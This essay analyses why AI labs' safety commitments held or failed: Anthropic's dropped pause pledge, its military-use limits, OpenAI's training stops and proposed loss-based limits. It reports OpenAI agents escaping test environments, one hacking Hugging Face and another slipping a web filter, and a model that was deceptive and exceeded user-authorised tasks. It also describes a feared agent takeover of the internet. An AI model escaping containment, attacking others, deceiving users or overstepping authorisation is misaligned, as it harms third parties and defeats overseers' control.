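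A change of belief describes some people at Anthropic better than others. Karnofsky writes that a large voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for responsible scaling policies, and that he doesn't think unilateral commitments were ever a good idea. He had less to change his mind about than the colleagues who told outsiders that Anthropic's policy was binding. A company can appear to change its beliefs when one group within it wins an argument against another.

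Expected defection by rivals is harder to dismiss. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. So it gave up the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do.

This makes the abandonment self-fulfilling only if some rival would have been willing to pause had it trusted Anthropic to do the same. Karnofsky denies that this was true of the leading companies. He thinks some developers not far behind would have treated a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, the forecast was simply correct. But by September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were discussing how to slow down together. This suggests that at least two important rivals were more open to restraint than the forecast implied, though their views may have changed in the meantime.

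The second-generation model fits best because Anthropic could have kept its promise but expected to lose more by keeping it than by abandoning it. The simple model needs one addition, since it doesn't explain why Anthropic abandoned the promise before it had lost anything by keeping it.

A short calculation suggests why a company might withdraw a safety promise before it applies. Suppose the company is sure it would break the promise if it ever applied, and sees a 60 percent chance of that happening within two years. Breaking the promise then, when the company has a dangerous model, would do 10 units of damage to its reputation, while withdrawing it now would do 4. The expected damage from waiting is 6, so the company withdraws now unless keeping the promise in the meantime brings benefits worth more than 2 units, for example by attracting staff. If the chance were only 30 percent, the expected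 damage from waiting would be 3, and the company would wait.

These numbers are invented, but Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He also considered the change urgent because the old policy was already distorting the company's plans. The Swiss central bank was in a similar position in 2015, when each month it defended its cap on the franc added to the loss it would take when it stopped. People who rely on such a promise should therefore expect trouble as the condition gets closer, even before a model meets it.

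Anthropic has continued to lose goodwill since February. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Most of their anger concerned the use of AI to build better AI, so it is an imperfect measure of how much goodwill Anthropic lost by dropping its promise to pause.

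### Limits on military use

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it kept another promise under much more direct pressure. The US Defense Department had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the military used Anthropic's models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to let anyone use the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded permission to use the models for any lawful purpose.

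Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0, and gave him until the evening of 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to cancel the contract, declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or use emergency powers to force it to cooperate. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was too unreliable to choose targets without a human, though he did not rule out autonomous weapons in the future.

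Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which the government normally reserves for companies with links to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night. Anthropic's finance chief later told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, many times the value of the contract.

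Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the government, finding that it had probably punished the company for speaking out. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. These early rulings did not settle who was right, and together they gave Anthropic only partial relief.

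This dispute resembles a speculative attack more than competition between developers does, because the Defense Department wanted the company to break its promise, gave it a deadline, and made holding out more damaging. The company still expected such harm months later. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors in October that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

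### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

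OpenAI had set the standard and run the tests itself, so it could probably have released the model without outsiders learning of the results for some time. Its decision not to is fairly good evidence that the standard constrained it. But withholding the model also had commercial benefits, since businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI might have had to pay for any damage it caused. The delay was also brief, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

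### Why two promises held

| | Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic's military limits | OpenAI's alignment standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it apply | A judgement that safeguards are too weak for a model | A request for one of two named uses | Poor results in the company's own tests |
| What it achieves if rivals don't follow | Little, in Anthropic's view | Anthropic's models stay out of those uses | OpenAI's customers avoid a flawed model |
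| Main cost of keeping it | Lead | Revenue and political support | Delay to one product |
| How long the cost lasts | Possibly years | Unknown | Weeks |
| What happened | Dropped before it applied | Kept | Kept |

The two Anthropic cases make an unusually good comparison because the same leaders made both decisions within days of each other, so a difference in character can't explain why they kept one promise and dropped the other.

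Anthropic kept its military limits even though they may have put billions of dollars at risk and nobody could say when the dispute would end. A general reluctance to give things up therefore cannot explain why it dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors earlier that month, so it could afford to lose a good deal of revenue, and it could keep training models at full speed. A long pause would have used up its lead, which it could not replace by raising money.

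How much a commitment depends on rivals seems to matter just as much. Anthropic did not drop its limits when OpenAI reached an agreement with the Defense Department within hours of the deadline. Those limits still kept Anthropic's models out of uses it thought wrong, even if the department could buy another company's models. By contrast, Anthropic thought a pause would achieve little, or do harm, unless others paused too. A promise about what a company will take part in can survive a rival's defection more easily than a promise meant to reduce the total danger.

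The military limits were also clearer. The department had publicly asked for something Anthropic had ruled out, so staff and customers would have noticed if Anthropic had given in before the public deadline. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the same limits, so Anthropic's own staff would probably have objected strongly. By contrast, Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by publishing a new version of a long document, before any model had required a pause. OpenAI's standard was less visible than either commitment, which suggests that clarity to outsiders helps but isn't essential when keeping the commitment requires little sacrifice.

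Three cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, especially since the promise to pause was at a disadvantage on nearly all of them, but they do suggest what to expect from the current policy. Anthropic's promise to keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons has a good chance of lasting, because it is fairly specific, applies whatever rivals do, and requires Anthropic to spend money more than give up its lead. The duty to delay a highly capable model while Anthropic is clearly ahead is more like the abandoned promise to pause, because it depends on a judgement about rivals and the company would have to give up its lead to keep it.

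## Pledges to pause or slow development

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their training in the second half of 2026 for safety reasons. Most of these delays lasted only weeks, and the companies had promised hardly any of them in advance.

People use "pause" for conditional promises and pledges about the pace of development, but also for calls on others to stop and for actual stops, which were often never promised.

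Someone who calls for a pause gives up very little by doing so. In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, then announced his own AI company that July. No leading developer stopped. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time.

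More recently, Sam Altman said at the UN Security Council that developers should delay training a model unless they can make an extremely strong case for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). That would be a demanding promise if OpenAI made it for its own models and named someone else to judge the case.

### Two stops at OpenAI

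In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a different, unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level.

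By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs continued.

This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and it is the closest thing so far to a real test of a conditional promise. The promise partly held. The pause was expensive, but it covered only some of OpenAI's development. The company also described its evidence about Astra as preliminary and announced that it would revise the framework. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI could reply that it used the time to build better safeguards, which was the purpose of pausing,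 but it alone decided when they were good enough.

On 20 September another agent escaped. It was meant to access only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more testing. The stop lasted 11 days.

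OpenAI has also made a much smaller conditional promise. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. A rule like this may apply many times a year, so it could build up a record of compliance, but outsiders would need to see the alerts and the responses to check that record.

### From an essay to a delay

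Anthropic seemed to take a different position in mid-August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause was a response to incidents reported on 30 July and 4 August, so it was almost certainly under way when Anthropic said none was necessary. The two statements may be compatible because the pause was only partial, but the public learned of it after most of the training had resumed.

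In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could get out of control. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

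He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, so the rest of the plan remained a proposal. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea of slowing down. Altman had already told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

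On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published statements. Anthropic disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training, from November to January. It also promised that after training each model that "advances the frontier", it would wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment, which leaves it free to stop.

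OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its September stop came "at a real competitive cost" but named no outsider to verify future stops.

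### How much of the lead a delay uses up

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table uses three months for "a few months".

| Delay | Length | Share of a 3-month lead over US rivals | Share of a 6- to 12-month lead over China |
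|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: some reinforcement learning | 14 days | 15% | 4–8% |
| OpenAI, September: most capable models | 11 days | 12% | 3–6% |
| Anthropic, November to January: pre-training | At least 42 days | 46% | 12–23% |
| Anthropic's wait after each new model | 14 days | 15% | 4–8% |
| Amodei's proposed legal minimum | 60–90 days | 66–99% | 16–49% |

Amodei has an interest in these estimates because a short lead makes his company's delay look more generous. The percentages are also upper limits, since other research continued during every delay.

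Anthropic's delay may use up far less than 46 percent of a three-month lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate that postponing pre-training by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic's research falls behind by the same two or three days, the delay uses up about 3 percent of the lead. Customers may still have to wait six weeks longer for the next model, so the delay could be quite expensive for Anthropic without adding much time for safety.

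Whether such a delay counts as pacing depends on the definition. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when AIs above a given level of capability are developed, and by that definition three days is very little. According to Axios, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. On her view, a six-week delay could be plenty if the safety work was finished by then.

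The waiting period works differently, because the company can go on using its old model for research. Suppose a new model makes research s times as fast. A company that waits w days before using it loses about

w(1 − 1/s)

days of progress. With a 14-day wait, that is 2.3 days if the new model speeds up research by a fifth, 7 days if it doubles the speed, and about 11 days if it makes research five times as fast. With a 75-day wait, the losses are 12.5, 37.5 and 60 days.

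The wait is therefore easy to accept now but will become harder to keep as AI does more of the research, which is also when it matters most. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay them by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain.

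### What would have happened anyway

Some of this delay would probably have occurred without any pledge. OpenAI had strong reasons to stop agents that were attacking other companies, whatever its safety framework required. Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April, after problems began to appear faster than staff could fix them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. Both steps came before anyone at the company signed the July employee statement about pacing.

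A chip shortage can also make a training pause cheaper, because the company can use the freed chips to serve paying customers. OpenAI had such a shortage in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much computing power.

It is harder to say what Anthropic would otherwise have done in November. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pre-training models and already planned to spend the next six weeks on their later training. If ordinary causes would have delayed the next run by four weeks, for example, the decision delayed it by only two more weeks.

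Anthropic could answer this by showing outside evaluators its training schedule from before the decision. The evaluators could compare the planned start with the actual one and check what the chips were used for in between. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, so this would not require a new institution. It would be better if the evaluators could publish their conclusion without Anthropic's approval. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding the weakness of relying on company reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

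### Who would notice an early end

If Anthropic secretly started pre-training in December, many of its staff would know. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought someone would blow the whistle on such an obvious breach. Investors could also sue, because Anthropic is now a listed company and its chief executive has made a specific public claim about the delay. Its chip suppliers might see heavy use but couldn't easily tell pre-training from other work.

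A breach of the 14-day wait would be much easier to hide. A few researchers could try the new model on their experiments on day 5, and nobody outside the company would notice. It may even be unclear what counts as a breach, such as when an engineer uses the model to fix a bug in software that both the safety and capabilities teams rely on. Anthropic would need to log which models each research team uses and let the evaluators read the logs.

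A third commenter doubted that Amodei would fake a pause now, because he would lose trust for very little gain, but did not rule it out in the last few months before superintelligence. Similarly, a government that only pretends to dislike inflation keeps it low at first, because losing trust early would gain it little.

### Looking for a shared stopping point

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor AI. He would base the limits partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026) reports that the loss on OpenAI's private test was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, models began solving mathematical problems that researchers had failed to solve for years. Pachocki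 expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

A limit on loss would avoid one weakness of a compute threshold. If developers learned to train a better model with the same compute, that model would have a lower loss, so the limit would still apply to it.

The companies' scores are not comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, which lowers the loss on each one. Suppose two equally good models read the same file, each with a total loss of 900. One splits the file into 1,000 tokens, so its average loss is 0.90. The other splits it into 1,200 tokens, so its average is 0.75 and it appears to have passed the 0.76 mark. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, but the scores would still not be comparable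 because each company tests its models on its own private code.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied by publishing the company's own loss curve. He thinks a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which the measure doesn't account for, and that this might be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability.

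A neutral evaluator could run every company's models on the same secret text and add tests of the finished models. That would make a usable limit, though companies would have to give the evaluator access to unreleased models. 苏 also reports suspicion that OpenAI wants shared limits to buy itself time. The suspicion may be fair, but a limit that helps OpenAI catch up could still make everyone safer.

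### Pressure to resume

Customers, investors and governments can make a delay harder to continue. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look careful without slowing down so much that customers leave for a more capable model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

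Heath (2026) thought in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI's pause in August would probably have caused a strong market reaction if the company had been listed. Anthropic announced its own delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Its shareholders can now react every day instead of waiting for the next fundraising round. But the founders control most shareholder votes, so a falling share price would pressure them mainly through staff, who are paid partly in shares, and through the higher cost of raising money.

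The White House has resisted a slowdown, largely because of competition from China, but it hasn't opposed everything the companies want. Amodei writes that the administration's Accord on Super Intelligence supports steps similar to embedded evaluators, and he praises its plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. These measures don't require American companies to give up any of their lead, which may be why the administration finds them easier to accept.

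David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused the companies of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit themselves, and dared them to slow down voluntarily. This is a reasonable test, because a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would rather not give anything up first. Anthropic's delay is some evidence against the charge, but it isn't conclusive, since a company might accept a delay of a few weeks to get a law that kept competitors out for years.

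A company that declines the dare may still sincerely want everyone to slow down, but think that stopping alone would only change which company is in front. One way to judge whether a rule is a form of capture is to look at who would bear the burden. A waiting period for the most capable models would mainly affect Anthropic and its largest rivals, while a licence that every developer needed would be hardest on small companies.

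### How far to slow down

Amodei opposes a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and thinks it can be built safely. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This conditional promise has a very weak trigger, because only the company's leaders can know what they believe.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used rough numbers to defend Anthropic's decision not to stop alone. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds the decisive AI quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks worse than continuing. The argument is weaker if Anthropic might not be first. If it has a one-in-three chance, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome only from 60 to about 67 percent. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates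 the field. If this acceleration lowered the chance of a good outcome by more than about 7 points, stopping would be better for the world.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing.

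Amodei's figures support part of this objection. In his September essay, he says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the American companies can delay by at most the length of their lead before China catches up. He puts that lead at 6 to 12 months, so even the high estimate only reaches the low end of the year or two he mentions.

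The best reply is that China's progress may depend partly on America's. Chinese developers can learn from American models, and they need chips that the United States can restrict. Suppose American companies are 9 months ahead and slow to half speed. If China continues at full speed, it catches up after 18 months, and the slowdown has gained 9 months. If China slows by a quarter because it has less to copy and fewer chips, it catches up after 36 months, and the slowdown has gained 18. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

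So a domestic slowdown could gain a useful year or so, but probably not the many years that Lifland wants. The dispute is mostly about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei's plan could succeed without China if a year of careful work would be enough. If the work would take ten years, only an international agreement could provide the time, and a short American slowdown would be worthwhile mainly if it helped to bring about that agreement.

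### What a run would look like

Developers could abandon a waiting period almost invisibly, whereas currency speculators have to sell in a market where the central bank can see them. Suppose several companies have agreed to wait 60 days before using new models for research. One releases a model surprisingly soon after its last. Its rivals suspect that it skipped the wait, so they shorten their own, and the next models come out even faster. The agreement could break down months before anyone announced that it had.

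The model with slight uncertainty suggests that this danger will grow. As before, a limit survives if its strength is above the threshold G/(G + K), where G is a company's gain from leaving a limit that falls and K is its loss from leaving one that stands. Suppose leaving always does 1 unit of damage to a company's reputation. At first, new AI models speed up research only a little. A company that leaves alone gets a head start worth 0.2, and one that others leave behind loses 1.5. K is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, G is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the threshold is 0.38. Later, new AI models speed up research a lot. The head start is now worth 0.6, and a company left behind loses 3. K falls to 0.4, G rises to 2, and the threshold rises to 0.83.

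A limit of strength 0.6 would therefore hold at first and fail later, even if the companies trusted one another as much as before. If the head start became worth more than 1, each company would want to leave even if all the others stayed. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that companies should set up inspections and penalties while they still give up little by waiting.

Shareholders may sell, and customers worried about falling behind may leave, because the company seems likely to keep its promise. If Anthropic's share price rose on rumours that it would resume training early, that would suggest investors thought the delay was costly, but it would not show that the rumours were true.

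### The next tests

Anthropic's delay will first be tested in January, when the company must start pre-training or postpone again. The delay could have been sincere even if pre-training starts on time, since the safety work may be finished by then. But Anthropic should be able to say which standard its security and alignment meet that they did not meet in November. If it reports only that six weeks have passed, the sceptics will have a stronger case. A second postponement just after a rival released a better model would be much stronger evidence of commitment than the first.

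Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post worried about the timing, because the new Congress also takes office in January. A company that wants to influence AI legislation has a reason to look responsible while lawmakers are deciding. If Congress passed a weak law or none, that reason would largely disappear, and the company might abandon the 14-day wait.

Anthropic's pledge to wait will be tested when the company finishes its next frontier model. It could publish the dates when training ended and when researchers first used the model to improve its successors, and have an evaluator confirm both.

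The most revealing moment for OpenAI will come as its loss approaches 0.70. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in December that "we must establish a stopping point", but OpenAI has not committed to a number. If it names one while its models are still some way short, and says what it must achieve before going further, outsiders will have a conditional promise they can test. A number chosen after the models have passed 0.70 would be much less useful.
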